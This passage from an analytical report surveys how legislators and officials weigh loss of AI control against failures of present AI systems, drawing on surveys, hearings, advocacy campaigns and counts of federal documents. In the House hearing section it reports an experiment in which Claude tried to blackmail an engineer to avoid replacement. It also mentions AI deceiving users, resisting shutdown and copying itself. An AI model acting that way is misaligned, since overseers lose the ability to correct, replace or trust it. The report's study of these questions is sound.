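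Many respondents probably expected AI to escape control in ways that do damage but fall well short of mass death. The institute defined a catastrophe as one that kills at least 10 million people, and 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause one by 2050. About 26% put the chance at 10% or more. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. These figures would be surprisingly low next to a one-in-three chance of losing control within ten years if respondents thought the loss would be permanent.

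The institute then asked what chance of catastrophe would be tolerable in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. The most common answer, given by 35%, was less than 1%, while 12% would accept a risk of 20% or higher. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's estimate of the risk with the limit they found acceptable. The survey's most quoted finding is that 61% put the risk at or above their limit. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions, so the 61% is about 34 people, less than a third of the whole sample. Both questions used ranges. About 25 people chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and nine chose the same range for both, so the risk they had in mind could have been above or below their limit. The claim elsewhere in the report that most respondents think the risk exceeds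 their limit is wrong, since only 45% of the 56 clearly did.

Even so, the finding is valuable because it reflects caution as well as belief. A person who expects AGI in 2032 may be delighted about it, but rating the risk above an acceptable level implies that something should change. The finding also covers more than loss of control. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen could cause a catastrophe of this size, and respondents worried most about misuse of that kind.

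### Both worries in one ranking

The institute also asked respondents to rank the top three threats from AI to US national security. Of the survey's questions, this one comes closest to measuring worry about human-level AI and worry about the failures of present systems on one scale.

| Threat from AI | Share ranking it in their top three | How it relates to the two worries |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% | Mostly neither, since the AI does what its user wants |
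| Automated disinformation and manipulation | 51% | Mostly neither, for the same reason |
| Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems | 39% | A present failure of robustness |
| People gradually ceding agency to AI | 39% | A slow form of loss of control |
| AI inferring sensitive information from open sources | 6% | A present threat to secrecy and privacy, but not a malfunction |

A failure of present AI systems and a form of loss of control tied for third place, well behind the fear of what hostile people might do with AI that works. This order is unsurprising, because security officials spend their careers on adversaries. But it suggests that debating whether governments care more about human-level AI or about today's faulty systems can leave out the main worry for many of them.

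The tie is weak evidence that the two worries matter equally to respondents, because each option covers only part of the worry it represents. Someone afraid of a sudden loss of control might not have chosen "gradually ceding agency", and someone afraid of unreliable systems might not have chosen security flaws. In their written findings, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no figure for unfairness. Either the institute did not offer it as an option or fewer than 39% chose it. Even a low ranking would be hard to interpret, because people asked about national security may not think to include a benefits office that treats some families worse than others.

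Although 87% of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources, only 6% ranked this among the three greatest threats, the lowest figure in the table. Officials can widely agree that AI has a capability and still do little about it, and the same could be true of their forecasts for AGI.

Reliability was more prominent when respondents could answer in their own words. A distinct group called current systems error-prone and insisted that AI should support human experts, not replace them. One complained of "almost total reliance on LLMs, which are highly unreliable", referring to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Another thought that AI should play no part in national security decisions. Others worried more that colleagues underrated AI, and some thought the community expected too much of it in some areas and too little in others.

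The nuclear questions, which 42 people answered, drew the strongest concern about present failures. When respondents ranked the risks of using AI in nuclear weapons systems, 62% put erroneous or ambiguous recommendations in their top three. The same share chose automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) under time pressure. Half were concerned about putting current and near-term AI into nuclear command and control, while 21% viewed it positively. They most feared an accident, such as a false warning that led to a launch during a crisis. These are ordinary reliability failures, and worrying about them doesn't require believing in AGI.

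In another question, the institute asked each respondent to divide 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with other technologies. The combination with software and cybersecurity received the most, at 22 points on average. The same format could provide a better comparison of the two worries. Officials would divide 100 points between preparing for loss of control and fixing the systems that agencies already use, which would show how they rank the two.

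### What they would restrict

The respondents were less cautious about the general pace of AI than their estimates of risk might suggest. When the institute asked how to balance speed and safety, 38% wanted to weigh them equally, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Shanahan and Reiner describe this as tilted toward caution, but the difference between the last two groups is about three people. Respondents' views were still far from the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026, which put speed first. Only 2% strongly prioritised speed.

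They were much more united about particular uses. Some 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% opposed letting AI start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. 56% would ban autonomous weapons that can kill without human authorisation, and 52% would rule out AI in mass surveillance. Agreement was highest on nuclear weapons, where a rule would change little because US policy already keeps launch decisions away from AI. Autonomous weapons are a harder test of officials' willingness to restrict AI, because armed forces want them.

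The institute asked which kind of system developers should prioritise, offering four combinations of high or low autonomy with a general or narrow purpose. Only 10% of respondents chose highly autonomous, general-purpose systems, which are what companies pursuing AGI are trying to build. The other three combinations each drew between 22% and 28%. Respondents who preferred another kind of system may not have wanted to stop development of this one, however, and the question did not mention what a rival country might build.

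About three quarters of respondents rated testing and evaluation as effective in preventing catastrophe, more than any other measure, although many doubted that the government could test AI systems independently. International coordination ranked last, yet 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, so some respondents supported treaties without expecting much from them.

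In the full report, 93% of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions endorsed some form of standard, which the institute reported in its press release as support for mandatory regulations. Of the 42, 36% chose a mixture of federal baselines and rules for each sector, 31% chose standards set sector by sector, and only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. The institute also asked the group whether operators could rein in an AI system that went beyond its assigned task online. None were highly confident that they could, and 48% thought it depended entirely on how people had built and deployed the system.

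### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Political scientists surveyed 524 local elected officials in the United States in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. Such officials rarely have any say over frontier models, but they help decide whether police forces and housing offices buy AI software.

The officials expected benefits such as innovation and better infrastructure. Their fears included more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, none of which requires human-level AI. Many felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about AI. A majority supported government oversight, including policies on data privacy, unemployment caused by AI, and the safety and fairness of AI systems. Fairness received little attention in the national security survey, probably because those officials do different jobs from the people who run local services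 and because researchers asked them different questions.

Party mattered less to officials' support for AI regulation after ChatGPT's release than before it. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently in both years, but a majority of Republicans came to support it between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT is a plausible cause, because it made AI familiar to people who had never thought about regulating it. The open letter and public warnings of 2023 may also have contributed, and two surveys a year apart cannot separate these influences. They also cannot show whether hearing about human-level AI made officials care less about present failures. Testing that requires experiments like the one on state legislators.

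These results are now mainly of historical interest. The officials answered when AI could barely complete short programming tasks. A majority supported regulation in 2023, but that is poor evidence of what local officials want in late 2026.

### Legislators and their staff

No published survey of legislators, parliamentary staff or European officials from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover concerns about both human-level AI and the failures of present AI systems. The available surveys cover related questions, and several predate 2025.

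In Britain, the polling company YouGov surveyed members of Parliament for Appraise, a network concerned with AI policy. *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. DIGIT reports that YouGov also asked a representative sample of more than 100 members about particular uses of AI for Appraise. Two thirds were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, and 46% with AI making decisions about credit scores and insurance premiums. The 46% figure is about the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring legislators' concern about unfair or unreliable decisions, but a member could dislike automated credit scoring for other reasons, such as the lack of anyone to appeal to.

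American surveys have focused on who should regulate AI and whether anyone will. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, from about 2024, found that 13% of respondents thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, compared with 82% for a bill renewing the powers of the aviation regulator. This measures respondents' expectations of Congress, and even people who badly want a law can expect it not to pass.

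HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that in a more recent survey of congressional aides by CNCT Capitol Pulse, 57% wanted a combination of federal and state AI rules, and 37% wanted federal rules alone, the approach President Trump was promoting. Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (February 2026) notes that about 12,000 aides work in Congress and that their average age is 27. Neither account gives the number who responded. The result matters for whether states can keep their own AI laws, but it does not show which AI risks concern aides, who could want state rules because of biased hiring software, superintelligence, or a general belief in states' rights.

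The largest of these surveys, by the consultancy Penta Group, questioned 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff across Congress, the administration and federal agencies. In *AI use surges among policymakers*, Hawkins (2026) reports that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which puts it level with experts and web searches. These figures measure use of AI rather than fear of it, but officials who use AI have a personal reason to care about its reliability, because a chatbot's mistakes can now enter policy.

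*What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, by the campaign group ControlAI, reports that more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a statement on the extinction risk from superintelligence by February 2026. ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024 and asked them to sign. Its tally cannot replace a survey, because it counts only those who agreed and reveals little about what the others think. But the signatures are public, so the signatories took a greater risk than the anonymous survey respondents, since voters and colleagues can hold the signatures against them.

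## What legislators say in public

Public statements cover many more legislators than surveys do, because almost every member of a parliament makes speeches, gives interviews or posts online. These statements are harder to interpret than survey answers, because members choose what to talk about, committee chairs choose the witnesses, and a member who never mentions a risk may never have had a reason to.

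### What members of Congress have said

In January 2026 an independent analyst published a review of what every member of the US Congress had said about AI, relying mostly on language models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored members on how far they treated AGI as a real prospect, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove their views. On the China scale, members scored 0 if they never mentioned China or thought it irrelevant, 50 if they treated competition with China as one motive among several, and 100 if they spoke of a serious race and gave no other motive.

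About 20 members, or 4% of Congress, treated AGI as a real prospect. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from another 151, more than a quarter. The analyst compared the scores with ratings of each member's ideology and found no visible link between party and belief in AGI. The scores for existential risk were mostly noise, although most of the members with the highest scores were Democrats. Members of both parties talked about China constantly, and the most conservative were more likely to talk only about China.

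The analyst's list of believers in AGI contains 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. The analyst described Sanders and nine of the Democrats as at least somewhat concerned about safety, but gave only four of the Republicans a similar label, one of them with a "maybe". The other seven people on the list mostly worried about losing to China. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, said that the finish line of the race might be AGI, which clearly expresses belief in AGI but treats it as a reason to go faster.

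Three of the members of Congress most concerned about AI safety have technical training. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a degree in computer science. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Beyer has argued that Congress cannot ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. Their training may have helped them take the risk seriously, but three people are too few to establish that.

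The figure of 20 is very rough. Some of the quotes have little to do with AGI. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is on the list for calling AI one of the century's most consequential technological changes, which someone could believe without expecting human-level AI. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, is on it for a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that superintelligence will kill everyone. Claude may also have missed statements by members who belong on the list. The analyst checked the published quotes and some of the scores, and considered the scores reasonable but noisy.

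Some of the quotes were already years old in January 2026, and all of them predate the release of Mythos and the security incidents of that summer. Repeating the exercise would cost about $300, and newer models would probably do it better.

The review's biggest gap for comparing the two worries is that the analyst did not score concern about present failures. A member who had spent years fighting biased hiring software would appear in the results only as someone uninterested in AGI. The review shows that few members of Congress had publicly taken human-level AI seriously by the start of 2026, but it cannot show whether they paid more attention to the systems already in use.

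### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Hearings allow a more direct comparison, because the same members can raise either worry at the same hearing. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted passages of testimony into themes and looked for ideas that industry witnesses introduced and senators then repeated.

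Three such ideas stood out. The first was that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Sam Altman told the senators that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer or deal with climate change, but later ones might. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" at the next hearing. Leach argues that senators often dropped witnesses' caveats in this way.

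The second idea was that nobody can stop AI. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. He knew some experts wanted a pause, but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." The third idea was that American AI carries American values and has to stay ahead of China's.

Leach concludes that these ideas pushed aside present harms, including discrimination, wrong answers, scams against older people and damage to the environment. In Leach's account, the promised benefits were mainly responsible, because they made the harms seem worth accepting. Critics often say instead that talk of extinction distracts governments from such harms.

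The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Leach picked representative statements and did not count them, so we can't tell from the paper how much of the 15 hours went to present harms. Two of the six hearings were entirely about current problems, one on journalism and one on election deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), though neither was mainly about unreliable or unfair systems. Leach also overstates the industry's dominance. The main text gives a count of ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but the appendix lists all 21 witnesses and labels only eight simply as technology industry. Three more have mixed labels, including Yoshua Bengio, a university professor who has called for a pause.

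In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a licensing system that would have covered both advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It never became law, but few proposals from Congress have addressed both worries so directly. Given this proposal, Leach is too harsh in taking Blumenthal's remark as a sign that the senator would not consider regulation to slow AI down or limit its developers' power.

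### From beating China to losing control

The mood had changed by the time Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. The Commerce Committee called its hearing "Winning the AI Race", and 22 senators attended. In 2023 Altman had suggested an agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful AI systems. Now he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential".

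In the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, said America could either follow its own tradition of entrepreneurial freedom or copy Europe's "command and control policies". He mocked colleagues who wanted tests for AI "discrimination" and official guidance documents, which he likened to something out of Orwell. Cruz was attacking rules about present failures, and his remarks suggest that a politician who wants less regulation may dismiss worries about present failures and human-level AI together.

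In written testimony to the senators, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman called AGI a "weakly defined term" and explained that OpenAI uses it to mean a system that can handle increasingly complex problems in many fields as well as people do. Hardly anyone at the hearing discussed the subject. The summary of topics in Tiber Creek Group's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) includes export controls, energy, copyright, deepfakes and wireless connections, but not loss of control. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, noticed almost no mention of catastrophic risk and none of existential risk. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he slept better knowing that the witnesses were at the wheel, since he worried about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about the "singularity", a point at which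 AI would begin to improve itself very quickly, and Altman replied that the prospect called for excitement, humility and some caution.

Present failures received a little more attention. In thezvi's retelling, which is a comic paraphrase except where it quotes, three Democrats raised them. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked how OpenAI tests for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked who independently checks the accuracy of Microsoft's Copilot. Ed Markey of Massachusetts spoke about discrimination in mortgages and hiring and promoted a bill against it.

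Technical standards for measuring AI are relevant to both worries, because they could help with reliability as well as control. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to support such standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), three said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

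Seven weeks later, members of a House committee talked about loss of control at length. The committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party met on 25 June, and the transcript is in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Of the 14 members who spoke, four clearly raised the possibility that AI could escape or resist human control:

- Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight a rogue army of machines. He announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.
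- Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Jack Clark of Anthropic told him not to worry, because companies do such research and publish it. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."
- Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, expected AI to be able to conduct its own research and development soon, sometimes in ways people could not control, and asked where the red line was.
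- Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an advanced system that the whole world would then have to deal with.

Tokuda also connected the two worries. She said people were still struggling to manage models that "hallucinate exhibit bias and behave unpredictably", and that these were probably the simplest systems they would ever have to deal with. On this view, the failure to fix today's systems is evidence of how hard later ones will be to manage, so the two worries do not compete. Her time ran out before anyone could answer, and she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

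Other members had the same expectations but focused on keeping the United States ahead. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, because he thought the first country to build superintelligence would probably become the century's superpower. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said what the committee had heard had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. He then asked about the location of data centres and whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Moran agreed that AI capable of building its successors would cross a critical red line, but he also thought America could win if government got out of innovators' way.

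The choice of witnesses probably explains much of the contrast with May. All four Senate witnesses ran companies that sell AI, chips or computing power. The House committee heard from Clark, who expected extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 and described the blackmail experiment in his opening statement. It also heard from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who described a race towards superintelligence as "humanity against time". Several of the members' questions followed up on what these two had just said. That makes the questions weaker evidence of settled beliefs, but it also suggests that legislators engage with loss of control once somebody raises it.

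Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark whether high-risk AI should face mandatory third-party checks. Clark said it was too early and that the country first needed agreed tests, ideally within a year. By November 2026, Clark's chief executive was asking for a law requiring outside testing.

The newsletter Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* treated the June hearing as a turning point that showed a level of awareness "unthinkable just months ago". It also gave strong evidence against that reading: in the same week, Congress seemed ready to bar state regulation of AI for ten years without passing any federal rules in its place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium a few days later, though many senators objected to it for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as child safety and states' rights.

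The hearing and the January 2026 review of Congress are not independent evidence, because the review illustrates the views of both Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda with remarks they made at the hearing.

On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with executives and academics, shortly after Anthropic had limited access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities. A news report republished as the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an unusually wide mixture of fears:

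| Member | Concern |
|---|---|
| James Walkinshaw (Democrat, Virginia) | Federal staff putting sensitive data into chatbots |
| William Timmons (Republican, South Carolina) | AI-made pornography that uses a real person's likeness |
| John McGuire (Republican, Virginia) | AI refusing to let US forces use lethal action, on moral grounds |
| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat, Arizona) | The use of AI in the war with Iran, and its energy use |
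| Dave Min (Democrat, California) | A public revolt if Congress fails to prepare |
| Eli Crane (Republican, Arizona) | That the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction" |

Crane raised his fear in a question to the panel. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a think tank generally friendly to the industry, said he did not think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Burlison, one of the 21 supposed believers in AGI, compared a company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

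McGuire's fear is the hardest to classify, because a weapon's refusal to follow orders would be a small loss of control as well as what a commander would consider unreliability. Yet many people who fear loss of control would be glad if AI sometimes refused to kill.

None of the concerns in the news report was about a system that makes mistakes or treats some groups worse than others. Pornographic deepfakes harm real people now, but the software that makes them is doing what its user wants. Leaked data is a failure of security or office discipline. As in the survey of national security officials, misuse, war and energy seem to have competed with human-level AI for members' attention more than reliability and fairness did. But a news report leaves things out, and a committee that handled housing or employment would probably have discussed discrimination.

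Three sessions of different committees are too few to establish a trend, but they show that by April 2026 a Republican could seriously ask in public whether AI would destroy humanity, a question Sheehy had treated as a joke a year earlier. None of the questions committed the legislators who asked them to any action. Krishnamoorthi went furthest by promising a bill, but a law requiring AGI to be "aligned with human values" would need a way to test for alignment, and no reliable test exists.

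### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's contacts with parliamentarians, describes the group's British campaign. Between September 2024 and February 2026 the group gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff alone. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%. The rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

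Many of them knew little about how AI is made. They were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to. The behaviour emerges from training, and experts do not know how to reliably prevent it. Their surprise suggests one reason why legislators may neglect loss of control. A person who assumes that software does only what programmers tell it to will see a rogue system as science fiction, or as a problem that can be solved by dismissing the programmer.

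The statement legislators were asked to support notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contrasts specialised AI, which helps growth and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". It says Britain can secure the benefits and limit the risks by keeping the government's promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

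Signing this statement commits a politician to less than the headlines about extinction suggest. The first sentence only reports what other people have said. In the last, signatories support regulation without specifying a bill, a deadline or a threshold, and Labour had already promised such regulation in its 2024 manifesto. The boldest claim, about superintelligence and security, includes no date. The statement does not mention the ban on developing superintelligence that ControlAI itself wants. The signatures are good evidence that these politicians consider concern about the danger respectable enough to endorse publicly, but much weaker evidence of what they would give up to reduce it.

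Even so, the text was harder to sign than it may look now. Staff and MPs who saw it early predicted that nobody would add their name to a statement containing the word "extinction". The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues and the numbers grew more easily. Most political campaigns succeed this way, but the later signatures partly reflect trust in the earlier signatories, so they are less independent as evidence of belief.

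By 5 May 2026 the total had reached 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the other legislatures. The figures come from an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found and which collaborates with ControlAI. They disclosed the conflict of interest, let ControlAI comment on a draft, and concluded that donors should give it more money. García Martínez works for the campaign, so no independent account supports either version, although the signatures are public.

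About 48.5% of politicians signed after a meeting, not counting those who already supported the cause or who signed by email or before their meeting began. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of a briefing, but the figure is not a measure of support across Parliament, because politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. The 93 signatories at Westminster are only about 6% of the two Houses.

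The evaluation also attributes the 125 signatures to just over 160 meetings, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 48.5%. At that rate, 160 meetings would yield fewer than 80 signatures, so at least about 40 signatures must have come in ways the rate doesn't count.

lgonza compared the speed of ControlAI's campaign with that of eight others. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year. ControlAI won 125 supporters in 16 months, which puts it near the top, and it started with no contacts in Parliament and an unfamiliar subject. But the 16 months start in December 2024, and García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would add about three months. The evaluators also chose the comparisons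 and judged how demanding each campaign's request was. The campaign was still fast, though perhaps a little less so than the evaluators suggest.

Some supporters have gone beyond signing. In January 2026 peers discussed superintelligence in two debates in the House of Lords, one of them specifically about an international moratorium, and questioned ministers about a ban. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru proposed an amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, to the government's cyber security bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that was reasonably likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale, seriously damage national security or cause severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies,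 including superintelligence.

The amendment is better evidence of seriousness than the statement, because it would give someone a power and a duty. It also partly covers both human-level AI and the failures of present systems. It defines an emergency by the harm, not by how intelligent the system is, so a minister could use the power against an unreliable system that was bringing down the electricity grid. The power would not help people with smaller grievances, such as a family wrongly denied benefits. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza wrote in May.

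Present harms also helped ControlAI's case. García Martínez reports that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was adequate and to try to understand AI better. Campaigners have an interest in seeing such connections, but a legislator who has dealt with one kind of AI harm is plausibly more willing to hear about another.

Meanwhile, the companies were talking to people with more power. Using official records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its DeepMind division alone had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside the industry had 28 in total.

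This comparison is not quite fair, as lgonza acknowledges. ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, whose meetings do not appear in the records, and a minister for technology has good reasons to meet technology companies. The count also does not show what ministers and companies discussed. Some company leaders warn about loss of control themselves, and others want contracts or cheaper electricity. Still, the comparison suggests that 125 signatures are weak evidence of what the British government hears from day to day. People harmed by faulty systems also have to compete with the industry for ministers' time.

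ControlAI has started similar work in Canada and the United States. One employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and lgonza says these meetings led to several hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, the group briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in more than 90 offices, over a similar period.

### Leaders outside the United States

Heads of government speak about AI more cautiously than campaigners do, and their words are more likely to reflect a policy. In October 2023, shortly before hosting the summit at Bletchley Park, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people should not lose sleep over it and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Sunak set up an institute to test frontier models but declined to impose duties in response to the risk.

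The boldest forecast by a European leader came from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris in February 2025, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. On 20 May, at a conference on the European Union's budget, she presented this expectation as the Commission's own. She said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year."

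The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission for its evidence. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reports that the Commission eventually supplied statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI. In November, MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) summarised an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the remark and seek independent scientific evidence. More than 200 scientists and scholars signed it within about a week.

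The Commission neither retracted nor defended the forecast. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios. This position is reasonable, but it differs from von der Leyen's original statement.

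The critics were right that von der Leyen, who heads an institution with its own scientific service, should not have based a forecast on three executives who profit when governments believe it. But she was more right than her critics about the forecast itself. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to score exactly, but models advanced so quickly in 2026 that her remark was much closer to the truth than the old date of 2050. Todd's comparison of past forecasts, in which company leaders did better than most experts, also supports her.

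The remark is weaker evidence of how the Commission saw the risks. Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* quotes the sentences that followed, in which von der Leyen said that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget and that the budget would "need to respond fast". She was using AI to argue for flexible spending. The quoted passage does not mention jobs, security or control, as it might have if she had really expected machines to reason almost as well as people within a year. She had been more explicit about the risks in September 2023, when she quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament.

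Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that such language does practical harm. Both are critics of the industry, and Shrishak signed the letter to von der Leyen. They object that the Commission, in its plan for AI, expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and that a related strategy calls for organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions. They also criticise plans to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years, despite the strain on electricity supplies. Their other example of a credulous politician is Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digital affairs, who said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence. He too was arguing for investment, in a speech about making Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

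Shrishak and Birhane are right that European leaders mention human-level AI mainly when they want to build more AI. But if people stopped talking about AGI and superintelligence, as Shrishak and Birhane propose, it would be harder to hold those leaders to what follows from their own forecasts. A leader who expects AI to match human reasoning soon has reason to fund people who can test it as well as data centres that can run it. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that by the end of July 2026 the Commission had moved some way in that direction, with a team of 38 officials.

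## Counting which risks official documents cover

Official documents are a steadier guide to policymakers' attention than hearings, where what a legislator says depends partly on who chose the witnesses. This is because drafters have to decide which dangers to name and how much to write about each. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts the risks that appear in 684 US federal documents on AI. It is the best study for comparing the two worries because it scores every document for both in the same way. But human-level AI is not one of the risks it counts, so the results show which dangers officials and legislators wrote about, not whether they expected AGI.

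### How the researchers scored the documents

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It holds most federal AI laws and regulations proposed or enacted since 2020, most executive orders, and a selection of agency documents. Hung and colleagues used the documents whose last major activity, such as being proposed or voted into law, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

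MIT researchers had earlier condensed 74 existing lists of AI risks into 24 categories, from toxic content to environmental harm. Each document received one of three scores for each category:

- 1 if it does not mention the risk
- 2 if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures
- 3 if it sets out measures against the risk with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more

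A document scores above 1 only if it addresses the danger itself. For example, a document that creates an oversight board does not cover "governance failure" unless it explains how oversight might fail.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, scored the documents. It had performed best when researchers compared several models with expert human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are too few to test how well it spots rare risks. Only about one document in 18 mentions AI pursuing its own goals, so six typical documents would probably contain no example. Small errors also matter more for rare risks. If Claude wrongly recorded this risk in 2% of the documents that lack it, those mistakes would account for about a third of the mentions it recorded.

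The scores yield two measures:

Breadth = documents that mention the risk / 684

Depth = documents that score 3 / documents that mention the risk

Claude found that 38 of the 684 documents mention the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, and that ten of those 38 treat it substantively. Breadth is therefore 5.6% and depth is 26.3%.

### Unreliable systems get the most attention

Four of the 24 categories are especially relevant to the two worries.

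| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | Documents treating it substantively | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |

The first category includes poor reliability and robustness. The last is the closest to loss of control, since it covers AI that acts against its designers' or users' goals, perhaps by deceiving people, seeking power or copying itself. "Dangerous capabilities" also includes deception and self-copying, along with the ability to help design weapons. That category applies whether the harm comes from a malicious user, a misaligned system or a fault.

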